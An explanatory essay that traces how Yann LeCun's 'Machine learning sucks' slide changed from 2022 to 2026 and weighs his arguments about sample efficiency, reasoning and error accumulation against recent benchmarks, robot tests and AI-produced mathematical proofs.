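# Yann LeCun's "Machine learning sucks" slide and the argument against imminent AGI

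## What the slide says and how it has changed since 2022

Yann LeCun is a French-American computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for his work on neural networks, the layered programs behind most of modern AI. He is a professor at New York University (NYU) and executive chairman of the start-up AMI Labs, and he was previously chief AI scientist at Meta for years. Since at least July 2022 he has shown audiences a slide with the heading "Machine Learning sucks! (compared to humans and animals)". Machine learning, the field in which LeCun made his name, is the branch of AI in which a program learns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer.

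The slide lists things that machines do badly and animals do well. In several of LeCun's talks it comes right after the title, and it opens his case against the common belief in the AI industry that large language models (LLMs) will soon lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). LLMs are the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and AGI means AI that matches people at nearly all mental tasks. LeCun has rewritten the list more than once, and some of his 2022 claims are no longer on it.

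### The two slides at Les Houches

In July 2022 LeCun lectured at a summer school on statistical physics and machine learning in Les Houches, in the French Alps. His slides, *From Machine Learning to Autonomous Intelligence* (2022), begin with praise for what neural networks already do, from speeding up MRI scans fourfold to predicting the structure of proteins. Under the title "Current ML Sucks!", he then asks where the self-driving car, the virtual assistant and the domestic robot are. He made this complaint over two slides, as an insider who wanted more from the field.

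One of them deals with learning. Supervised learning, which trains a model on examples that people have labelled with the right answer, needs many labels. Reinforcement learning, which trains by trial and error with a reward for success, needs "insane amounts of trials". Systems trained either way are "specialized and brittle". Each does one job and tends to fail when conditions differ from those in its training. They make "stupid" mistakes and have no common sense. Animals and people learn new tasks very quickly and understand how the world works.

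Elsewhere in the lectures, LeCun attributed this need for data to the limited information a learner gets from each example. Reinforcement learning yields a few bits on some trials, because a reward is a single number that arrives only occasionally. A label provides between 10 and 10,000 bits. Self-supervised learning needs no labels, because it hides part of the data and trains the model to predict what is missing. When the missing part is the next stretch of a video, LeCun estimated the yield at millions of bits per sample. That figure overstates how much a learner gains from video, since most of the bits in a frame describe useless details, such as the position of each leaf on a tree. Still, the ordering is reasonable, and it helps explain why the 2022 list doesn't criticize self-supervised learning, which LeCun had come to recommend. He urged the students to move away from labels and rewards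 as far as they could, if not altogether.

The other slide is about reasoning, and its heading includes the qualifier "(plain ML/DL, at least)". DL is deep learning, the use of networks with many layers. Such a network passes its input through a fixed number of layers, so it takes the same number of computing steps for an easy question as for a hard one. LeCun's list begins with this limit and ends with "Do not reason" and "Cannot plan". He wrote that people and some animals can predict the consequences of their actions, reason in chains of any length, and plan a complex task by breaking it into a sequence of smaller ones.

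The reasoning behind the step count is that some problems need more steps than any fixed number of layers provides. This applies to a network that answers in a single pass. LeCun allowed for exceptions by writing "most of them anyway". Programs that play board games were among the well-known exceptions, since they all search through possible moves, as he pointed out in *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI* (2025), a talk at NYU.

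LeCun may have used the slogan before Les Houches, and the complaint behind it is certainly older. In a Harvard seminar of May 2021, *Energy-Based Learning* (2021), he set out three challenges for the field: learning from fewer labels and trials, learning to reason, and learning to plan long sequences of actions. He asked how humans and animals learn so quickly, and answered that their learning is neither supervised nor reinforced. He also warned against mistaking the limits of supervised learning for limits of deep learning itself. The later slogan is ruder, but he objects only to particular ways of training and using neural networks and has never proposed abandoning them. In February 2022, Meta AI's blog post *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) made the comparison more politely, contrasting a teenager who learns to drive in about 20 hours with AI training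 that takes millions of labelled examples and simulated trials.

### After ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In July 2023, LeCun gave a keynote by video link to an MIT meeting, *The impact of chatGPT and other large language models on physics research* (2023). He had revised the slide for this talk, *Objective-Driven AI* (2023). He kept the lines on labels and trials, and removed those calling systems specialized, brittle and prone to stupid mistakes. He added that self-supervised learning "works great but..." and that generative prediction works only for text and other discrete kinds of data.

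LLMs are the great success of self-supervised learning that this line acknowledges. Their training hides the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word, and the model learns to predict it. The trained model is autoregressive, meaning that it produces one token, adds it to the text so far, and uses the longer text to produce the next. This suits language because there are finitely many possible tokens, and the model can give each one a probability. Nobody can list the possible next frames of a video in the same way, so LeCun argues that the method does not carry over to the physical world. This complaint is more specific than the one he made in 2022 and has a different target. The word "specialized" fairly described an image classifier but does not fit a model that translates, drafts letters and writes code. LeCun stopped using it on the slide just as such models became famous.

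LeCun moved the claim about reasoning to a separate slide on autoregressive LLMs, where it became "Do not really reason. Do not really plan". The earlier claim had covered most of machine learning and had not included the word "really". On the main slide he now only implied the contrast, by adding "Can reason an plan" (the slip is in the original) to the list of things that animals and humans do. He also moved the point about stupid mistakes to another slide, which describes the performance of LLMs as amazing and then lists their factual and logical errors. In the same talk he listed help with writing and code among the good uses of LLMs, and said they were not good for "Reasoning, planning, math" or for using tools such as search engines and calculators. On neighbouring slides he called such models "doomed", based on a short formula about accumulating errors.

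The text of the main slide hardly changed over the next two years. LeCun showed the same words in two more lectures called *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), at the University of Washington in January and at Harvard in March. By the time he spoke at NYU in September 2025, the heading had become "But Machine Learning Sucks!" The "But" follows on from two slides about Meta's smart glasses and the assistants that people will want in them. LeCun had also corrected one spelling mistake, but the slide still contained the typo "Can reason an plan".

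Other slides in these talks were milder than the heading. At Harvard in March 2024, LeCun granted that AI already outdoes people in some narrow domains, but complained that robots come nowhere near the feats of cats and dogs. Read with these remarks, the slogan is a comparison, and most of its meaning is in the words in brackets after "sucks". A machine can be extremely useful and still learn more slowly than a dog. His stronger claim made headlines that season. The Next Web's *Meta's AI chief* (2024) reported his view that LLMs "will never reach human-level intelligence", a prediction that the comparison alone cannot establish.

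### Five questions at Brown

LeCun gave the slide its largest revision for a lecture at Brown University on 1 April 2026. The heading in *World Models* (2026) is "AI sucks! (compared to animals)", with the humans gone from the brackets, and five questions replace the old list of faults. In short form they are:

1. Why can AI write code, pass the bar exam and win at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but not clear a dinner table, clean a house or learn to drive in 20 hours?
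2. Why can't it deal with continuous data such as video, sound and the readings of instruments?
3. Why do agents, systems that take actions and do not only answer questions, need huge numbers of examples to imitate, or massive simulation?
4. Why can't AI solve a new problem at first sight by searching for a solution?
5. Why can't it have common sense and understand the real world?

LeCun's switch to questions concedes less than it might seem, because a question that begins "Why can't" still implies that the thing cannot be done. The main change is in the first half of the first question. In 2023, and again at both lectures in early 2024, he listed mathematics among the things LLMs were not good for. By September 2025, a slide in his NYU talk said that AI systems pass the bar exam and prove theorems, and at Brown he made that concession on the headline slide.

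It is hard to reconcile with the question about new problems, because the olympiad sets fresh problems every year and a system that wins there has solved problems that were new to it. The remaining complaint must then be about how the system gets to its answer ("by searching for a solution"), or else depend on a restriction to physical tasks that the question does not state. The question about continuous data is also too broad. Later in the same lecture, LeCun presented two self-supervised systems, DINOv3 for images and V-JEPA 2 for video, as the best of their kind in the world. Both learn from continuous data, which AI can't deal with according to the slide. He evidently means the generative, token-by-token systems that dominate the industry, and he says so on other slides.

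The slide has covered learning speed and the physical world throughout. The 2022 version's "insane amounts of trials" became massive simulation in 2026, and the lack of domestic robots, included at Les Houches, is still there. LeCun was blunter in speech than on the slide. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he said that present systems fool people into thinking they are smart because they manipulate language, but that they are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world".

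LeCun has softened his claim about reasoning, though less than the headline slide suggests. Another slide at Brown says that agents built on LLMs go straight from a situation to an action, with "No reasoning" and no way to imagine what the action will do. Two months later, in a talk at ETH Zürich also called *World Models* (2026), he again opened with "Machine learning sucks" but described reasoning differently. He said that an LLM is coerced into reasoning by being tricked into generating more tokens, whereas people reason internally, without putting it into words. Each extra token gives the model another pass through its layers, so the fixed number of steps he complained of in 2022 still applies to a single token but no longer to a whole answer. He now objects to how LLMs reason, rather than saying that they "Do not reason". This objection is easier to defend when faced with a list of examination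 results, but it is harder to draw conclusions from, because a system that reasons in an inhuman way may still get the work done.

### From the slide to AGI and extinction

Neither AGI nor extinction appears on any of these versions. LeCun took up both at MIT in 2023, but on slides of questions and answers at the very end, an hour's worth of material away from "Machine Learning sucks!". People who cite the slide as a reason not to expect AGI soon, or not to fear it, are therefore relying on a longer argument, which can be put together from his talks as follows:

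1. Machines need far more examples and trials than people and animals do, above all for tasks in the physical world.
2. They plan badly, because they cannot predict what their actions will do.
3. Therefore human-level AI needs a new architecture, and larger LLMs will not get there.
4. Therefore AGI is not near.
5. Therefore AI poses no present danger of extinction.

Only the claims about learning and planning come from the slide. LeCun argues for a new architecture in the rest of each talk, where he presents his own candidate, JEPA, which predicts abstract summaries of the world instead of words or pixels. He told the MIT audience that human-level AI was "years to decades" away (he rejects the term AGI and holds that human intelligence is itself specialized). He has been consistent about the danger, and Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human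 extinction* that he was no more worried this October.

The "therefore" in that list needs more support. A field may need a new architecture and still find one quickly, and investors have given AMI Labs over $1 billion to look for it. LeCun also has reasons to be calm about extinction besides AGI being far off. He holds that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate and that designers can build obedience into the machines, and he would presumably still hold both views if AGI turned out to be close.

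## How fast people, animals and machines learn

LeCun's complaint about learning concerns sample efficiency, or how few examples or trials a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. At Brown, he gave three everyday examples: a 17-year-old learns to drive in 20 hours of practice, a 10-year-old can clear the dinner table and fill the dishwasher the first time they are asked, "without learning", and any house cat can plan highly complex actions. AI systems prove theorems, but he still has no domestic robot and no car that drives itself everywhere.

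He calls this pattern Moravec's paradox. The roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out in the 1980s that it was fairly easy to make a computer play draughts like an adult, but very hard to give it the perception and movement of a one-year-old. The usual explanation is evolutionary. Animals have been seeing, grasping and running for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has built much of that skill into their bodies and brains. Abstract reasoning is recent, so people do it slowly and with effort, and machines have less evolved skill to match.

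If that explanation is right, the paradox supports LeCun's argument but also complicates it. Some of what looks like quick learning in animals and children is ability they were born with. A foal, for example, walks within hours of birth, too soon to have learned how.

The examples also slightly overstate how fast people learn. Twenty hours of driving produces a novice, and novices crash far more often than experienced drivers, so a company could not sell a robot taxi that drove like a novice. The 10-year-old who clears the table "without learning" has already watched thousands of dinners end. LeCun should count that as learning, since he wants machines to learn mainly by watching. The cat is an example of planning more than of learning speed.

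### Counting the bytes

Later in the same lecture LeCun made a calculation that seems to point the other way. He compared the text used to train an LLM with what a child's eyes have sent to the brain by the age of four:

- LLM: 3 × 10¹³ tokens × 3 bytes each = 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes.
- Child: 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million optic nerve fibres × 1 byte per second = about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

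A person reading nine hours a day would need 400,000 years to get through the LLM's training text. LeCun still concluded that the four-year-old "has seen more data than an LLM". He used this comparison to argue that human-level AI needs data from the real world because text alone contains too little information.

People can learn a new task from very little data, yet a small child has already taken in more data than the largest models. These claims are compatible because the 20 hours of driving are examples of a new task, while the 16,000 hours are background experience. At LeCun's rate of one byte per fibre per second, 20 hours of lessons supply one eight-hundredth of the data a four-year-old has seen, and the learner driver has had 13 more years of visual experience since that age. LeCun seems to hold the sensible view that people learn new tasks from few examples because they have so much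 background experience. But that view means he can't fault machines merely for the size of their training data. His complaint has to be that they are still slow to learn a new task after all that training.

For language the human advantage is much clearer. If somebody talked to a child at 150 words a minute through all of those 16,000 hours, the child would hear about 140 million words. LeCun puts an LLM's training text at 2 × 10¹³ words, about 140,000 times as many. *What Children Can Teach Us About Building Better AI* (MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, 2025) quotes a similar comparison by the developmental psychologist Laura Schulz, who likened GPT-4's training data to the population of Tokyo and a child's to the people in one lecture room. The LLM also learns law, chemistry and dozens of languages, so the two learners do not reach the same level of skill. But a four-year-old can speak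 in sentences after hearing far fewer than 2 × 10¹³ words, and this is better evidence for LeCun's slogan than his calculation about the eyes.

That calculation has the same weakness as LeCun's estimate for video at Les Houches, because most of the raw bytes are redundant. A child who stares at a wall for an hour receives 7 billion bytes by LeCun's count and learns almost nothing from them. Text is far denser, since people have already picked out what was worth writing down. Some redundancy is useful, because a learner can predict a hidden part of a scene only if it is related to the visible part, but the total number of bytes still doesn't measure how much there is to learn. Children born blind get none of these bytes, yet they learn to talk, reason and find their way around. This counts against treating 10¹⁴ bytes of vision as a requirement for human intelligence, though it doesn't show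 that people can do without the senses altogether, since these children still learn from hearing, touch and movement.

LeCun's emphasis on the senses also reflects a view about understanding. In 2022 he and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that the knowledge of LLMs "begins and ends with more words". David Chalmers, a philosopher at NYU, takes this as a version of the old thesis that nothing can think unless it has at some time been able to sense. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), he argues that the thesis is false. He imagines a being with no senses or mental images that judges that one plus one is two, then proves that there are infinitely many primes. Because this description contains no obvious contradiction, he takes such a being to be possible unless someone can find a hidden feature of thought that depends on sensing. He considers several candidates, including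 the theory that every concept is partly made of sensory experience, which he finds plausible for "red" but much less so for "two".

Chalmers does not claim that LLMs think, and he accepts that a mind without senses would have limits. His slides for a March 2023 debate, *Do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* (Chalmers, 2023), give redness and how to ride a bike as two examples of what such a mind could not fully understand. The AI proofs of 2026 fit his argument well, since mathematics was his main example. But riding a bike is very similar to driving a car or stacking a dishwasher. Chalmers answers the claim that a system trained on text can't think, but he does not answer LeCun's complaint about physical skill.

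### Pretraining as a substitute for childhood

One reply to LeCun is that if background experience counts for people, it should count for machines too. Developers first train a model on a huge amount of general data, a stage called pretraining. On this view, pretraining does for the model roughly what evolution and childhood do for a person, so the fair comparison starts when both meet something new. An LLM can often learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Researchers call this in-context learning.

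LeCun accepts part of this. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, he said that a model pretrained on data from many sources could adapt to a particular experiment with little further data. He objects to what the models are pretrained on. The MIT computer scientist Jacob Andreas makes a related point in the article that quotes Schulz, saying that whatever evolution did to prepare infants for learning "really has very little to do with language". Pretraining on text may then be a poor copy of what evolution supplies, but it could still work, and tests can settle whether it does.

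In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, LeCun, the cognitive scientist Emmanuel Dupoux and the computer vision researcher Jitendra Malik make another argument against the reply. They write that AI models, once deployed, "learn essentially nothing" (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026). Learning is in this sense outsourced to human experts, who collect the data, design the rewards, decide the order of training and have to build a new version when the world changes. A toddler with a new toy, by contrast, can choose without anyone's help whether to poke at it, watch another child or listen to a parent.

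Dupoux and colleagues propose a design with three parts. System A learns by observing, as self-supervised models do. System B learns by acting, as in reinforcement learning, which they describe as "notoriously sample-inefficient". System M switches between the two and selects the data for each. To find good starting states for the whole design, they suggest an outer loop of optimisation modelled on evolution, with an inner loop that corresponds to an individual's development. They therefore also count evolution as part of what human learning requires.

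"Essentially nothing" is accurate about the weights of a typical deployed model, but too strong about what the model can do. A model that works out the rules of a strange game on the first level and applies them on the second has learned something in the ordinary sense. If it saves notes or code, it can keep some of what it learned for later use. But it doesn't get what a person gets from years of practice, which makes a skill automatic and lets other skills build on it.

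### Learning unfamiliar games

The best-known test of this kind of learning is ARC-AGI-3, from the non-profit ARC Prize. It consists of turn-based games on coloured grids, without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, what the rules are and what counts as winning. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) compares the number of actions the AI takes with a human baseline. If a good human solver needs 10 actions for a level and the AI needs 100, the AI scores the square of 10/100, or 1%. A system that finds the answer by long trial and error therefore scores almost nothing, so the test measures learning speed as well as skill.

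ARC Prize set its human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 by testing about 500 members of the public, without selecting for skill at puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra beat them. At one setting, the model used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Its best score was 99.9%. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games.

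Scores rose abruptly. ARC Prize's leaderboard, *Results*, shows GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in early July 2026, Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% later that month, GPT-6 at 99.95% in September and GPT-6.2 at 100% in November. Several smaller or cheaper models released in the autumn still scored below 10%, so not every LLM can learn quickly in this way.

GPT-6 Astra's score depended heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. Its best score in ARC Prize's standard harness, where it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, was 62.7%. Its 99.9% score came from a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. The second harness seems fairer for a comparison with people, because human players don't forget their thoughts between moves. The efficiency also refers only to the number of actions. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, while ARC Prize paid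 its human testers roughly $13 per attempted game, plus bonuses. A laboratory can also train its models on the public games or imitations of them, so part of the speed may come from practice with the format, though people who grew up with video games have a similar advantage.

Prior knowledge seems to help both people and LLMs. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) recorded 64 people thinking aloud as they played the 25 public games, and compared them with published records of LLMs. Where the timing could be checked, people recognised a rule before it first took effect in 4.0% of cases, compared with 7.3% to 11.3% for the LLM set-ups. One person took an object for a teleport pipe from a Mario game, and one model likened a game to peg solitaire. People explored without a definite hypothesis more often than the LLMs did, and described rules more loosely.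 The collection includes only successful human runs, so it provides little evidence about who fails and why. It does support the idea that pretraining gives an LLM expectations about a new game, as experience does for a person.

Models compare less well with people on a second benchmark. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) consists of 70 text games with hidden rules and goals. Many of the games require deliberate experiments. In one, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. For each game, at least one person won at the first attempt, while the best model, Claude Opus 5, beat 50. The human standard is high, since many of the players were puzzle enthusiasts and only one player had to beat each game. The tests ended in August, before GPT-6.

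Battleday and colleagues found no difference in speed between people and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the levels that both beat. People took 49 steps on average and the model took 46. This comparison leaves out the many levels where the model never found the rule. When the researchers told it the rules, its wins rose from 18 games to 69, so nearly all its difficulty was in discovering the rules rather than using them. Gemini 3.1 Pro is an older model, but the result fits LeCun's complaint better than the ARC-AGI-3 scores do, since a machine may learn as fast as a person in some cases and not at all in others.

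### Robots and driverless cars

Grid games are very different from physical household tasks, and ARC Prize itself notes that its environments are deterministic and closed-ended. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) is a closer test, in which general-purpose language models controlled a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model had five practice episodes per task and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It was then tested on ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

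This design measures learning from few trials. If a model does well, it will be hard to maintain that AI agents always need enormous numbers of examples or massive simulation. The test also involves the kind of retained learning that Dupoux and colleagues find missing, though the model retains it only as notes. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes an informal demonstration of how quickly such models can improve at a physical task. An OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and asked for a painting of the Golden Gate Bridge, and the results were very good after five iterations.

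Such systems may rely on skills that somebody else trained beforehand. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, language models mostly fail when they have to control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a pretrained controller. An LLM that learns a chore in five tries this way gets its balance and grip from the controller, which had its own training. This doesn't make the comparison unfair, because people also rely on reflexes they never had to learn, but the five tries are only part of the training behind the skill.

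Purpose-built robot models usually learn from demonstrations. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the designer of a set of tests says that a person remotely guides the robot through a task hundreds of times, and a model then trains on the recordings. He had "wildly underestimated" what this method could do with cameras and simple grippers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* gives a lower figure, fewer than 200 examples, for the different problem of adapting a model to a completely new robot. Hundreds of demonstrations are far fewer than the "insane amounts of trials" on LeCun's 2022 slide, but still far more than a 10-year-old needs.

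Most recent headlines about robots concern how well they perform after training. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced a new robot model, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) calls the company's most capable of this type. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 lists some of its gains over the previous model in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). Success at closing a toolbox lid rose from 0% to 93%, and success at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan rose from 0% to 52%. A humanoid using the model also sorted metal brackets on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success.

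These percentages don't show how much training the robot needed. In *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, the journalist 宋 (2026) quotes the head of Apptronik, the robot's maker, as saying that performance improved markedly after only a few weeks of further training. This is the closest thing to a learning speed, but it gives the training time rather than the number of examples. Google DeepMind also did not disclose the number of trials behind the 96%.

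The evaluation company Playground tracks how well trained systems perform on many robot benchmarks. Its *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the share of tasks the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% over a year, then to 43% in the next three months. LLMs now hold the top two places, ahead of every system designed for robots. Most tasks on real robots remain unsolved, and robots are still slow. LeCun is right that no robot can yet be trusted with the dinner table in an ordinary home, but Moravec's paradox is a weaker guide to the next few years than it was when he gave the Brown lecture in April.

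Machines can now drive, but they have needed vastly more practice than people, which supports LeCun's point. A learner who averages 30 miles an hour covers about 600 miles in 20 hours, while the cars of Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, have driven many millions of miles, and much more in simulation. Waymo sells rides without a human driver in several American cities, but only within areas that it has chosen and prepared. No company sells the Level 5 car that LeCun asks for, which would drive anywhere a person can.

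### Rare cases

LeCun has dropped "brittle" from the slide, but he still makes the complaint. In his conversation with Manyika, he said that developers can train an LLM on the common questions, but there is always a "long tail" of rare ones outside the training set. When asked one of these, a system that seemed very smart "suddenly looks totally stupid". Dupoux and colleagues add that a larger training set can't fix this, because real life keeps producing new cases and changes over time.

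The ARC-AGI-3 results count against the strong version of this claim, since an LLM that could handle only what it had been shown would do badly at games with unknown rules. But a high score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't guarantee success elsewhere. Battleday and colleagues tested an agent based on Claude Opus 5 that had scored 95.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, and on their hardest games it did no better than Opus 5 in a plain harness.

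Robots provide plainer examples. The Chinese outlet 新智元 covered a simulated robot contest among four leading models in *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. All four lost points when noise or an obstruction spoiled the camera image, and did worse than a specialised robot model at tasks such as opening doors and pouring. In one trial, a model correctly identified a cooking pot but gripped it too awkwardly to lift it. After the testers added a hint to hold the handles, it picked up the pot with both hands.

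## Reasoning, planning and the world models LeCun proposes instead

LeCun blames failures like these on the way LLMs produce their output. At MIT in 2023, he argued that LLMs spend a fixed amount of computation on each token and that their errors accumulate as the text gets longer. He intends both arguments to apply to any autoregressive model, however large.

### Fixed computation per token

Nearly all LLMs are transformers, a type of network that passes each token through the same number of layers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, review proofs that a transformer cannot solve certain simple problems if it has to answer immediately, such as deciding whether a route exists between two points on a map of one-way streets. A long route takes more steps to follow than the network has layers. The proofs assume some standard conjectures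 about computation that few experts doubt, so LeCun's argument is sound for a model that answers immediately.

It no longer holds once the model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, because the model can read the steps back and use them as memory. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that the benefit depends on how the number of steps grows with the input's length. If it grows only with the logarithm of the length, the steps help very little. If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can do tasks that need a running record, such as tracking the state of a simple machine. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, the model can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time, the class known as P. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) contains a similar theorem, that a transformer of fixed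 depth writing T steps can solve any problem that a logic circuit of size T can.

These theorems concern what a transformer could compute with the right weights. They don't show that training will find those weights, and the computation may take too many steps to be practical. But LeCun's argument was also about what the architecture allows. At MIT he contrasted the fixed computation of LLMs with his own design, which he called "Turing complete", meaning it could in principle compute anything a computer can. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer can imitate such a computer step by step, so an LLM that can write for as long as it needs is Turing complete too.

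LeCun's newer objection, that people reason without words, has better support. Some researchers build transformers that run their layers repeatedly on an internal state instead of writing tokens. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), earlier work has shown that these looped transformers can match a deterministic chain of thought in the same number of rounds, and can do strictly more when the number of rounds is small. Words may therefore be an inefficient medium for reasoning, which is a reason to modify transformers but doesn't prove that present ones can't reason.

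### The error formula

LeCun's other argument is a formula. Let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer "outside of the set of correct answers". Then the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

This shrinks exponentially as n grows, and LeCun concluded in 2023 that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". The results depend heavily on e:

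| Error rate per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.001 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.0001 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The table shows that dividing the error rate by ten lets the model write ten times as much with the same chance of success, so LLMs could improve on the hopeless-looking top row by making fewer errors. The formula puts no lower limit on e, so it can't show by itself that any particular length is too long for an LLM.

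It also treats every error as final. LeCun draws the possible answers as a branching tree, in which a model that takes a wrong branch never gets back to the correct ones. Whether that is true depends on the task. If a model writes a false step, detects it and starts again, the error doesn't matter to a reader who wants only the final answer. In that case, the e in the formula should count only the mistakes that the model fails to correct. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a study by the evaluation organisation METR, compared transcripts from an older GPT-4 model with those from a newer one. The newer model was much better at adapting to its mistakes, while the older one tended to repeat actions that had failed.

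The formula also assumes that errors are independent and that every token is equally risky. By September 2025 LeCun had added "assuming independence of errors" to the slide, but he kept the conclusion. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that only some 5% to 10% of tokens are decisive, such as a factual claim or a logical connective, and that the rest become easy to predict from context. If 9% of tokens are decisive, each with a 1% chance of error, and the others are safe, a 1,000-token answer is correct 40% of the time, compared with 0.004% if every token carried that risk. At 10,000 tokens, the figure falls to 0.01%. Accuracy still decays exponentially unless the number of decisive tokens grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest that it does, but they present this as a hypothesis and have not fitted their model to data.

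Dependence between errors can also make matters worse. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a deliberately simple task. They gave models a list that assigned a number to each of many common words. On every turn, a model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most models did the first step almost perfectly. Of those that had to answer without written reasoning, even the best fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

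Sinha and colleagues then planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns. The more they planted, the more new mistakes the models made, and larger models were no more resistant. One error made the next more likely, so LeCun's formula was too optimistic for these models. Models trained to reason at length before answering did not have this weakness. GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. If every step were equally likely to fail, a 50% chance of getting that far would require an error rate of about 1 in 3,000. Developers achieved this within about two years of LeCun calling the problem "not fixable", without giving up token-by-token generation.

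The task supplied the plan, so it tested only whether the models could carry it out. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) makes the same distinction when discussing LeCun's formula. It argues that accumulating errors explain how a model may fail to carry out a plan, but not whether it can make one. The formula therefore gives little support to his claim that LLMs can't plan.

### Longer tasks

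For agents, the important unit is the whole task, not the token. METR measures a task's length by the time a person needs for it, and estimates the length at which a given model's success rate falls to 50%. Toby Ord pointed out in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that METR's results roughly fit a constant risk of failure for each minute a person would need. Under that model an agent has a half-life, so one that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks.

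This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. But METR also found that the half-life was doubling about every seven months, so the risk of failure per minute was halving over the same period. LeCun could be right about the exponential form but wrong that the problem can't be fixed. Ord's model does support his point about reliability, since an agent can reach 99% success only on tasks about one-seventieth as long as those it does with 50% success.

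Researchers still disagree about exactly how success declines as tasks get longer. The experiments in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) favoured exponential decay in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success followed a threshold or dropped abruptly at some length. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant-risk model after an analysis by Gus Hamilton suggested that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. Human success also falls with task length, though more gradually on very long tasks.

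*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) has since shown that curves of this kind cannot establish that the risk of failure declines during a task. If some tasks are easy and others hard, and the risk per minute is constant within each, the only long tasks that still succeed are easy ones, so the average curve flattens as if the risk were falling. Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations, because an agent will tend to fail a hard task every time. Zhao's analysis of METR's repeated runs found no evidence of a falling risk, and for five leading models in one of the two datasets it pointed to a rising one. That result depends on assumptions that can't be checked against the data, and it may only mean that human time is a poor measure of difficulty for an AI. The overall risk has still fallen a lot, which is what matters for LeCun's "not fixable" claim.

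### Predictions and proofs

LeCun has also made testable predictions. In early 2022, in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Yann LeCun*, he described putting an object on a table and pushing the table. Everybody knows that the object moves too, but LeCun believed that no text in the world explains this. He said that a model trained on text, even a "GPT 5000", is "never going to learn about this". Early versions of ChatGPT, which had learned from text alone, could already answer such questions. LeCun was probably right that few authors state the rule, but people write constantly about trays, carts and spilled drinks, and a model can infer the rule from those descriptions. The example shows that he underestimated how much a model can extract from text, though it does not refute his broader view that text holds too little information about the physical world.

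In March 2023 LeCun predicted that people would abandon autoregressive models within five years. That period ends in March 2028, and the leading chatbots still produce text one token at a time.

His 2023 claim that LLMs were not good for "Reasoning, planning, math" has held up worst. In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP. This algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem had been open since the late 1970s. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper that uses a counterexample found by one of its models to settle the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. Computers have checked versions of both results.

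In a third case, the company Axiom Math announced in October that dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, had produced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups. The original human proof runs to about 15,000 pages, or very roughly ten million tokens. Under the error formula, a text of that length would have a 0.005% chance of being correct even with only one unrepaired error per million tokens. The agents finished in 24 days because software rejected faulty steps and the agents could try again.

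LeCun explained such successes in his conversation with Manyika. He repeated that prediction suits language because it has a finite number of words, and pointed out that a computer can run a program or check a proof. A system can therefore grade its own attempts and learn from the grades. Neither advantage carries over easily to video or to physical tasks in a kitchen. LeCun added that systems that generate many candidates and pick the best are "no longer pure LLMs", since they contain a form of search.

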